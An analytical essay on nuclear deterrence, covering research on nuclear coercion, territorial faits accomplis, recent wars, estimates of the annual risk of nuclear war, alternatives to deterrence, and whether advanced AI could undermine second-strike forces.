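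In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that if both sides are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones, an idea now known as the stability-instability paradox. Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control in Kashmir in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, and the fighting around Kargil killed hundreds on each side. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain both had nuclear weapons.

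Snyder's reasoning is in tension with Schelling's. If a small war can escalate out of control, it isn't safe to start one, so the more leaders fear losing control, the weaker Snyder's paradox should be.

Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent war between states that both have them. Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found that two nuclear states were far less likely to fight a war than other pairs, but more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) pointed out that earlier statistical work implied, implausibly, that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Using more suitable methods, they found no significant difference in wars or smaller clashes. There have been so few pairs of nuclear states that these studies could easily miss a real effect.

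### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

Compellence, which means trying to make an opponent change something, has a much worse record than deterrence. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one or more states demanded a change and threatened force. Several states sometimes made a demand together, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

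The study counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in 20% of cases, and those without them succeeded in 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%.

These figures count against the idea that nuclear weapons give states a large and general advantage in making demands, but they don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated success rates of 29% for nuclear states and 41% for others, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The nuclear states succeeded in only ten of 49 cases. Even if those cases were independent of one another, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 34%.

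They argue this is because nuclear weapons are of little use for getting what most demands ask for. The United States could not free its embassy staff in Tehran in 1979 by destroying the city, and Iraq stayed in Kuwait in 1990 despite the American nuclear arsenal. Using the bomb over such matters would have hurt the state making the demand far more than getting its way would have helped it, and the targets knew this.

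Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He started from Schelling's competition in risk-taking and added that a state with more warheads would suffer less in a nuclear war. In the island example, suppose the challenger had a larger arsenal and could destroy enough enemy weapons to halve its own losses, from 1,000 to 500. For a prize worth 5, it could then accept a risk of 1%, up from 0.5%. On this view, the side with more warheads should win more often, even when both could do each other terrible damage.

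Kroenig tested this on crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. According to South Asian Voices, his data cover 20 crises from 1945 to 2001, divided into 52 entries, one for each state facing each opponent. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

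The two studies can disagree this much because they measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way by threats, and most of their cases involve states without them. Kroenig asks which of two nuclear powers comes out ahead in a crisis, whether or not either made a demand. He takes his outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior project, a standard dataset on crises. About 85% of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. One entry counts as an American victory over the Soviet Union because Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo in 1964 and Moscow complained about it.

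In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig replied that scholars had long accepted these data and that his result had held up under a wide range of checks. But in *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues reanalysed his data and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable choices about coding and modelling. They thought that an assured ability to strike back mattered more than the number of warheads, a view closer to Jervis's. The 52 entries also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one side's victory in a crisis usually means the other side's defeat.

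So Kroenig's evidence for an advantage looks fragile. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's analysis also has a problem, because success rates don't always reflect bargaining power. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which a strong state demands 90% of whatever is in dispute, a weak state demands 30%, and each gets what it demanded half the time. Their success rates are the same, but the strong state gets 45% on average and the weak one gets 15%.

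States also choose which threats to make, and their opponents may give in before anyone makes a threat. The recorded crises would then be those in which both sides were unusually stubborn. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this. Many of the nuclear states' failures involved rather minor demands, and only 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. The results were also much the same after statistically modeling which threats states make. These checks help, but the subject of a demand doesn't show how much a state asked for.

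Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think this kind of selection has misled both camps. When states can foresee a crisis and avoid it, those that enter tend to be evenly matched, so we shouldn't expect the nuclear balance to predict the winner. When a threat surprises the target, the balance should matter more. An earlier draft of their work, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

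Even the most famous case, the Cuban missile crisis, is hard to classify. Kennedy demanded the removal of missiles that Khrushchev had only just put in Cuba, so either man could count as the challenger. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* used the crisis to ask whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings depend on such arbitrary labels. The United States had far more warheads, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, as Kroenig would expect. But Kennedy also secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey, and Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that he came to regard nuclear superiority as worthless. They think advocates of superiority have tried to extract concessions with weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe.

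### Taking land without asking

Most states that want a piece of territory occupy it without first threatening the owner, then wait to see whether the owner will fight to get it back. Political scientists call this a *fait accompli*. According to *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* in The National Interest, Dan Altman, who has collected data on every attempt at conquest he could find since 1918, counted 112 of these up to 2016. In the same period, states obtained territory by threatening its owner only 13 times.

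*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) reports that attempts to take over entire states have become rare since the Second World War, while attempts to take parts of them have remained much more common than scholars thought. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They tend to pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison, because the state that holds such a place is less likely to fight for it.

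Many scholars had credited the decline in large conquests to a new international norm against changing borders by force. Altman thinks most of the evidence for this fails. If governments had come to see conquest itself as illegitimate, small seizures should have declined too, but seizures of lightly populated, undefended places have not. He concludes that states are avoiding war rather than conquest. This fits fairly well with Waltz's picture of cautious governments, though most of the states involved had no nuclear weapons.

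A land grab can still fail or start a war. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book, describes data on 175 attempts up to 2024 and says that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. When Argentina seized the Falklands, its government expected Britain to accept the loss, but Britain retook the islands ten weeks later.

When a state gambles on seizing territory and succeeds, it can do so with very few casualties. In the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, a speaker recalls that when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it took about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of the navy from Ukraine, with only one Ukrainian casualty. The Economist, using separate data, noted that this was the first large conquest since the late 1970s.

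### Has great-power war gone away?

No two great powers have fought each other directly since American and Chinese troops fought in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. That 73-year gap is longer than the 43 years between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War, when many Europeans also believed that their continent's great powers had given up fighting one another.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, asked in 2018 whether the relative peace since 1945 could be luck. He took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and measured how often wars began and how their death tolls varied. He then simulated histories in which the underlying danger of war never changed, and found that stretches as quiet as the years since 1945 were not unusual. He estimated that the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

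This does not rule out a real improvement. The largest wars are so rare and so deadly that an improvement would take a long time to show up in data like these. Clauset also studied wars between states of all sizes, so his result is weaker evidence about the small group of states with nuclear weapons.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied how often states used force against each other and how deadly their wars became. After allowing for the number of states in a position to fight, he found no steady decline in the use of force over two centuries, although it fell after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into very large ones. However, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) found that wars between states have tended to kill fewer people since about the time of the Vietnam War.

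If the change is real, nuclear weapons may not be the reason. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that they were essentially irrelevant. In his view, the United States and the Soviet Union were fairly satisfied with what they had after 1945, and people who remembered the Second World War didn't need the bomb to persuade them that another would be a disaster. This is difficult to test, because the absence of an attack looks the same whether deterrence worked or nobody was planning one. Still, I would be surprised if the fear of nuclear war had made no difference to Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

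The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in its records, which go back to 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). It also counted a record 65 conflicts involving at least one state, 13 of which killed at least 1,000 people in battle during the year. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a paper for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses the programme's data and puts the total at more than 255,000.

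The conflicts that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists for 2025 include fighting between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan. None of the conflicts it names was fought directly between two great powers. Wars between states have become more common in the last few years, but the peace between great powers that Waltz and Jervis hoped to explain has lasted.

### Four recent wars

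In September 2023, after blockading Nagorno-Karabakh for nine months, Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian-run enclave and forced its leaders to surrender within about a day. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole Armenian population, left their homes and fled to Armenia. The enclave's government dissolved itself, and Azerbaijan has kept the territory. In August 2025 Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace agreement in Washington. Azerbaijan took by force what it had failed to get in thirty years of negotiation.

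Russia has gained much less from a far larger war. It invaded Ukraine in February 2022, failed to capture Kyiv or replace the government, and later had to abandon much of the land it had first overrun. At the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of the country, with no settlement. Uppsala University counted at least 94,700 deaths in the war that year, about 62% of all battle deaths in the world. Russia's nuclear weapons have probably helped to keep NATO troops out of the fighting. But they did not make Ukraine surrender, stop its allies from arming it, or prevent its troops from invading Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

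The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four days. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there with missiles. Both countries then used aircraft, drones and missiles against each other until a ceasefire on 10 May. Neither gained territory and both claimed victory. The episode gives evidence to both sides of the argument about the stability-instability paradox, since nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting but may have helped to end it quickly. India could say it had punished Pakistan, but it is too early to know whether it deterred the next attack.

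The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. AFP's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) reported that there was still no settlement on 1 December, despite a ceasefire in April, a memorandum of understanding in June and talks in September. Iran was trying to control shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, where several vessels had hit mines, and the United States was escorting tankers and blockading Iranian ports. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported that the two governments had already had to repair the truce once, by agreeing to stop a round of tit-for-tat attacks.

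The main American aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Officials cited in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) said much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably deep inside a fortified mountain. Iran refused to readmit inspectors while the war continued. One European official thought the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended", because it had strengthened Iran's hardliners and made the nuclear problem worse. Another said Iran now had every incentive to pursue a secret nuclear programme to deter future American attacks. An American official replied that the blockade was devastating Iran and had made major combat unnecessary, and President Trump, quoted in JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026), said he would do it all again.

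The war may not be over. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that in early November Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in negotiations. Less than two weeks later, JNS relayed a report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive. Defenders of the war can fairly point out that Iran still has no bomb. But the United States can't use air strikes to count the remaining uranium or bring it out of a mountain. It needs either Iranian cooperation or soldiers on the ground to do that.

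### What force has been good for

Schelling's distinction between taking a thing and getting someone to hand it over explains much of this record. Azerbaijan wanted land and was strong enough to occupy it. The land grabs Altman studied work the same way on a smaller scale. By contrast, the United States wanted Iran to give up a programme that Iran could move and hide, and Russia wanted tens of millions of Ukrainians to accept a government they did not want. In both cases the stronger side could do enormous damage without getting the cooperation it needed.

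Force has also been fairly good at preserving what a state already has. No country with nuclear weapons has lost its independence to an invader, though Mueller may be right that few were in much danger of it. But these weapons have been poor at stopping limited attacks, such as those on Israel, Britain and India, and have seldom won concessions from an opponent determined to refuse.

Calling violence ineffective is therefore too sweeping. A government may be able to seize a lightly defended strip of land and keep it for decades. It has much less reason to expect success, even with a large nuclear arsenal, if it wants to make a hostile population obey or a rival disarm and stay disarmed.

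## Can deterrence last for ever?

The futility argument holds that threats sometimes fail and that, over a long enough time, at least one failure is nearly certain. Kenneth Boulding gave a reason to expect this of nuclear threats. If there were no chance of the weapons going off, he argued, they would frighten nobody, and owning them would be no different from not owning them. So deterrence works only while some chance of nuclear war remains, and if that chance remains year after year, war will eventually happen.

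Because successful deterrence depends on some risk of nuclear war, *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* asks whether we should even want to reduce that risk.

Boulding's first step is less secure than it looks. An attacker fears retaliation if he attacks, but the risk of war also depends on whether anybody attacks. Suppose every government knows that an attack would bring retaliation nine times out of ten, and so nobody ever attacks. The threat is credible and the chance of war is zero, and it is logically possible for this to last for ever.

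Deterrence is much harder to sustain in practice. Forces that can retaliate within minutes can also launch by mistake, and leaders misjudge each other. Governments also create a risk of war on purpose when they make threats that leave something to chance. Boulding therefore seems right about deterrence as states practise it, but mostly because of faulty equipment and human error. People can reduce both, so it matters a great deal how large the risk is and whether it is falling.

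### How small risks add up

Let p₁ be the annual risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. The chance of getting through t years without a nuclear war is then

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₜ).

If the annual risk is always 1%, the chance of surviving 100 years is about 37%. If the risk is 0.1%, the chance is about 90% over 100 years and 37% over 1,000.

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that the cumulative risk of nuclear use keeps growing for as long as the weapons exist, even if the annual risk stays low. But it can keep growing without ever reaching 100%. If the annual risk falls fast enough, some chance of never having a nuclear war remains.

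| Annual risk | No war in 100 years | No war in 1,000 years | No war ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts near 1%, falls to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.1% after 900 | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 58% | 48% | 48% |

In the third row the risk in year t is 1/(100 + t). It falls for ever, yet the chance of survival works out at 100/(100 + t), which still shrinks to nothing. The test is whether the annual risks, added up over all future years, come to a finite total. With halving every 50 years they add up to about 0.73, which leaves a 48% chance of never failing. (This assumes a smooth decline. If the risk stayed at 1% for 50 years, then dropped to 0.5% for the next 50, and so on, the figure would be 37%.)

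So deterrence is not mathematically certain to fail eventually, but the conditions for avoiding failure are demanding. After 1,000 years of halving, the annual risk would be about one in 100 million. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021) gives roughly that figure for an asteroid strike big enough to cause extinction. It is hard to believe that armed forces could ever look after thousands of ready weapons so reliably.

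The risk of nuclear war has already fallen to almost nothing between some countries. Britain and France could each destroy the other's capital, but neither worries about it. This is because they stopped being enemies, and better threats had little to do with it. If the risk ever fell that low among all the nuclear powers, it would probably be for the same reason, and it would be odd to credit deterrence.

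Nobody knows the annual risk, which also complicates the calculation. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, and a constant risk of 0.5% would leave less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 years. But the chance given this uncertainty is about 45%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is only 0.01%, in which case the world has about a 90% chance of surviving. People who calculate the long-run odds from a single best guess will therefore tend to be too pessimistic.

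### What the years since 1945 can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, wrote in 2008 that people treat this record as proof that deterrence is safe and shouldn't be tampered with.

The record does rule out very high risks. If an event has not happened in n independent years, a rough 95% upper limit on a constant annual risk is 3/n. For 81 years, that gives 3.7%. If the annual risk were higher, 81 quiet years in a row would have been less than 5% likely.

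The record does much less to distinguish between lower risks. A constant annual risk of 1% would produce 81 quiet years about 44% of the time, and a risk of 0.1% would do so about 92% of the time. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, and anyone who already had good reason to believe in a 1% risk should still take it seriously.

Starting the count in 1945 also favours deterrence, because only one country had the bomb until 1949. Hellman starts in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, and this later start raises the limit to about 4.2%.

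Some writers also doubt that our survival tells us anything, because nobody would be here to count the years if a nuclear war had killed everyone. The philosopher John Leslie gave a good reply while writing about a different subject. A prisoner who survives a large firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

However, survival may distort the record of crises. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an anthropic shadow in 2010. Suppose crises occur at random and each has a 10% chance of ending in a war that leaves nobody alive. Survivors will then see, on average, 10% fewer crises in their past than they should expect in future. If the chance were 90%, they would see 90% fewer. The effect is large only if crises nearly always end in extinction, and most nuclear wars would probably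 leave some survivors.

### Do near misses show danger or safety?

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so analysts study the occasions when one seemed close. Hellman compares the years since 1955 to tosses of a coin that has always come down tails, meaning no nuclear war. Knowing that the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling would help in estimating the chance of heads, and near misses can help in estimating the risk of war in the same way.

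His other example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. Its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank, so its early steps had happened repeatedly before anyone died.

Several incidents during the Cuban missile crisis could have escalated to nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the crew, the captain thought war might already have started and ordered the torpedo armed, and another officer talked him out of it. On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home had only nuclear air-to-air missiles.

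A missile shot down a second U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy decided not to. Many of those advisers had wanted to invade Cuba, and none of them knew that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

The people involved disagreed about the danger. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, who sat in the same meetings, thought there was no real risk. Bundy and Dillon may have been right about what Kennedy and Khrushchev intended, but they could not allow for a torpedo that no American knew about.

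The alarm of 26 September 1983 is better evidence that the safeguards work. A new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the warning.

Petrov, who is often said to have saved the world, was one part of a system that was supposed to check alarms. If he had passed this one on, other officers might still have stopped it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American equivalent. From 1977 to 1983, sensors set off about 1,000 first-stage alarms. Six reached the second stage, at which a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack. No American alarm is known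 to have reached the third, when the president has to decide whether to launch.

Requiring both satellites and radar to indicate an attack looks like a very good filter in calm periods, but it gets weaker in a crisis. When tension is high, one of them can be enough, so Petrov's false alarm would have been more dangerous during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American commanders were prepared to treat even an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

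Near misses can therefore be evidence of danger or of working safeguards, depending on the details. It is reassuring when a procedure catches a fault as designed, but much less so when the outcome depends on which officer happens to be aboard a submarine. The political scientist Andrew Bennett adds that the known list of close calls is biased and incomplete because governments keep many of the records secret. He thinks that a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk, but that case studies can't give a precise figure.

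### How high is the annual risk?

Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, by which he means between a third of a percent and 3%. He rejects 10% because the world has survived too long for the risk to be that high. He also rejects 0.1%, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happened every 66 years, there would be about 15 in that time, and he doubts that the world could survive so many.

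The argument against an annual risk of 0.1% is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the risk is as high as 1%. Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like Cuba ends in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. One such crisis every 66 years with a 10% chance of war gives an annual risk of only 0.15%, and even a 50% chance gives 0.76%. Bundy's estimate of one in 100 gives 0.015%. Smaller crises and accidents would have to account for the rest of the 1%. Hellman lists many of these but has not worked out how much risk they add.

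*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes an earlier calculation by Hellman that considered only crises over Cuba. He estimated that an event capable of starting one occurs in 6% of years, that a third of these events lead to a major crisis, and that 10% to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use per year. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman recalls the last range as 1% to 50%, which would lower the bottom of the estimate to 0.02%.

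Barrett and colleagues studied only one route to war, in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They broke this into steps, gave each step a range of probabilities, and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The median chance of such a war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

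Crises would occupy only about 0.2% of the time in their main version, yet they accounted for about half the risk.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of the chance that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one such alarm, in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from a submarine. Russia did not launch. For events that have never happened, their method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one alarm and no launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next alarm would lead to war, which seems far too high. They admit that the method probably overestimates the probability of some steps, though the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail.

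The largest survey of specialists gives lower figures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among members of the American public. The table converts these into annual rates over about 20 years.

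| Estimate | Event | Annual risk | No such event in 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% | 37% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | US–Russian war by false alarm | 0.9% | 40% |
| Williams and colleagues, public | At least 10 million deaths | 0.5% | 61% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 78% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 95% |

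These estimates can't all be right. Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone is more than three times the experts' figure for all causes of nuclear catastrophe combined. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events settled fairly quickly, and nobody can check their record on disasters that might happen once in 2,000 years. But the models depend on guesses, some of which seem too high. An annual risk of a few tenths of a percent is probably a reasonable working figure, though it could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

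Specialists have also been too gloomy before. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, which Williams and colleagues review, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or about 2.2% a year. There was none. (A single surprise of that size doesn't prove much, since they thought it 80% likely that nothing would happen.)

### Is the risk falling?

Hellman treats future risk as constant only for convenience, because nobody can predict when the most dangerous months will come. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021.

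The risk rose sharply again after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts from autumn 2022. In October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, and in November the firm Good Judgment put the chance at 5%. Both figures are far above estimates for an ordinary year, though a single detonation in Ukraine would not have been a global nuclear war.

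The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. This has probably done more to limit the damage a nuclear war would do than to make one less likely. But New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, as GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse* notes.

The promise of American protection has also discouraged allies from building their own nuclear weapons. Washington's words and actions are weakening that promise, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 may have been the first in a series of nuclear crises.

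Governments could still reduce the risk. In Barrett and colleagues' model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that six measures, including a secure network for leaders to talk over in a crisis, would together halve the risk. But the same experts gave that network only a 15% chance of being set up.

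One such halving would be welcome, but the 48% chance in the earlier example requires another every 50 years, forever. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written in the late 1950s, that deterrence would be "the product of sustained intelligent effort". The effort since then has been intermittent, and nothing in the last few years suggests that the risk is falling steadily.

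### Why each generation accepts the gamble

Rendall and colleagues regard the failure of deterrence in the long run as a statistical near-certainty, yet they observe that states and societies behave as if deterrence will succeed for ever. "Near-certainty" is too strong if the risk might fall quickly, but it is fair if the risk stays roughly where it is.

Matthew Rendall explains this behaviour in a 2026 paper in the *European Journal of International Relations*, which he summarises in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. People widely believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far worse when one finally comes. Those alive today enjoy most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Each generation in turn may therefore find this trade-off attractive, until war breaks out.

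If the risk of nuclear war is a constant 0.5% a year, a president who serves eight years has about a 4% chance of facing one in office. Over a generation of 30 years, the chance is about 14%. If the first generation is lucky and avoids a nuclear war, the next still faces the same 14% chance, even though it can point to a longer record without one.

Rendall doesn't think the public is being cynical. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians believe a nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. They think it lies in the distant future, or that they can do nothing about it.

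Rendall concludes that nuclear weapons do more harm than good once all generations count. Whether he is right depends on how likely and how deadly the wars would be. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight a war every 50 years that killed 60 million people, or 1.2 million a year on average. Suppose also that the weapons prevent all such wars, but that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. They would then save lives on average only if the annual risk of nuclear war was below 0.12%. The superforecasters' estimate is below that and the others are above it, although most of them also count much smaller wars. Rendall's case is strongest if a nuclear war would do lasting damage to civilisation, because the acceptable risk would then be far lower.

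### Would anything else last longer?

Even if deterrence cannot last for ever, giving it up makes sense only if some alternative has a lower risk, or a risk that falls faster.

Countries that gave up their nuclear weapons would still know how to build them. In "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009), Schelling imagined a disarmed world in which a dozen countries had plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and to strike their rivals' facilities first. Any serious crisis could start a race, and whoever finished first might use the new weapons before the others caught up. He thought this world would be nervous, and possibly more dangerous than one in which several countries could always retaliate.

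The American writer Jonathan Schell had looked at the same possibility in *The Abolition* (1984) and found it encouraging. He argued that if everyone knows how to rebuild, that knowledge is itself a deterrent. Rearming would take weeks or months, whereas a leader who receives a missile warning has minutes to respond. In the disarmed world Schell proposed, a faulty sensor could not start a nuclear war, and any war that did start would begin with only a handful of warheads. The races to rearm that Schelling described seem a real danger, but Schelling was comparing disarmament with a fairly reliable form of deterrence. Schell's case looks stronger if false alarms make up as much of the present risk as Barrett and colleagues think.

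A world government could in principle stop countries from rearming. Some scientists and politicians called for one after 1945. By Rendall's account, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required such measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. But a common government doesn't abolish war. The Taiping Rebellion, fought inside a single empire from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people. Most of the conflicts Uppsala University counted in 2025 were also within countries. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that the prospect of a world government would encourage factions to prepare for a world civil war, since each would want to control the government.

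A world government might also become a tyranny. Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states because he feared that a universal monarchy would end in soulless despotism and then in anarchy. Past tyrannies have often fallen to foreign enemies, but this one would have none, and AI might help it last much longer.

*After Nuclear Deterrence* (Herzog, 2026) describes a research group that is studying the conditions under which states could feel secure without nuclear threats. Britain and France already feel secure from each other without them, but it took centuries of war and a common enemy. Nobody knows how to produce the same result between India and Pakistan, or how long it would take.

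Even a clearly better arrangement might be dangerous to reach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deterrence carries a 0.5% risk of nuclear war each year, while replacing it would mean a 2% risk each year for 20 years and 0.1% a year after that. Over 50 years, keeping deterrence gives a 78% chance of avoiding nuclear war, against 65% for replacing it. The chances are about equal after a century, at around 61%. Over 200 years, replacing deterrence is much safer, with a 56% chance against 37%. A government that wanted the best chance of avoiding nuclear war would therefore keep deterrence if it looked only 50 years ahead, but would start replacing it now if it looked 200 years ahead.

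## Would advanced AI strengthen deterrence between states or break it?

Deterrence works only if some nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack. If AI could find or disable all of them, a state could attack a nuclear rival without being ruined in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that advanced AI might let a state locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles that the rival managed to fire.

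### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

Missile submarines are hard to find because the sea is large and noisy. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into a million patches, ten of which contain an enemy submarine. Its sonar detects a submarine 99% of the time, but also gives a false alarm in one of every thousand empty patches. The navy will have about 1,000 false contacts and ten real ones, which is far too many to attack. Now suppose it adds a satellite sensor that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. If the navy counts only the patches where both sensors report a submarine, it will have about one false contact and an 82% chance of having found all ten submarines.

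Engineers call this sensor fusion. AI could be very useful for it, because no human staff could compare so many signals in time. But the invented figures depend on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes, and an enemy can try to fool both at once. If it sends out fifty underwater drones that look like submarines to both sensors, the navy has fifty more false contacts.

The navy also has to act quickly. Half an hour after it locates a submarine moving at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere within about 67 square kilometres, and after a day, within about 155,000. An attacker therefore needs to know where every submarine is at the same moment. Mobile launchers on land present a similar problem. AI can search satellite images for these trucks, but they can wait in tunnels.

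An attacker might instead hack or jam the command links that carry launch orders. The weapons would survive, but nobody could use them for a while.

Missile defence on its own has to be almost perfect. If 400 warheads are launched and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, four will get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is below 2%. Defence is much more useful after a first strike. If the strike destroys 380 of the 400 warheads and the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining 20, two will get through on average, and there is a 12% chance that none will. AI could therefore weaken deterrence by improving several of these methods, even if it perfected none of them.

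### Fearon's case that retaliation would survive

James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a state could escape retaliation only with a first strike that eliminated its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects AI to provide neither.

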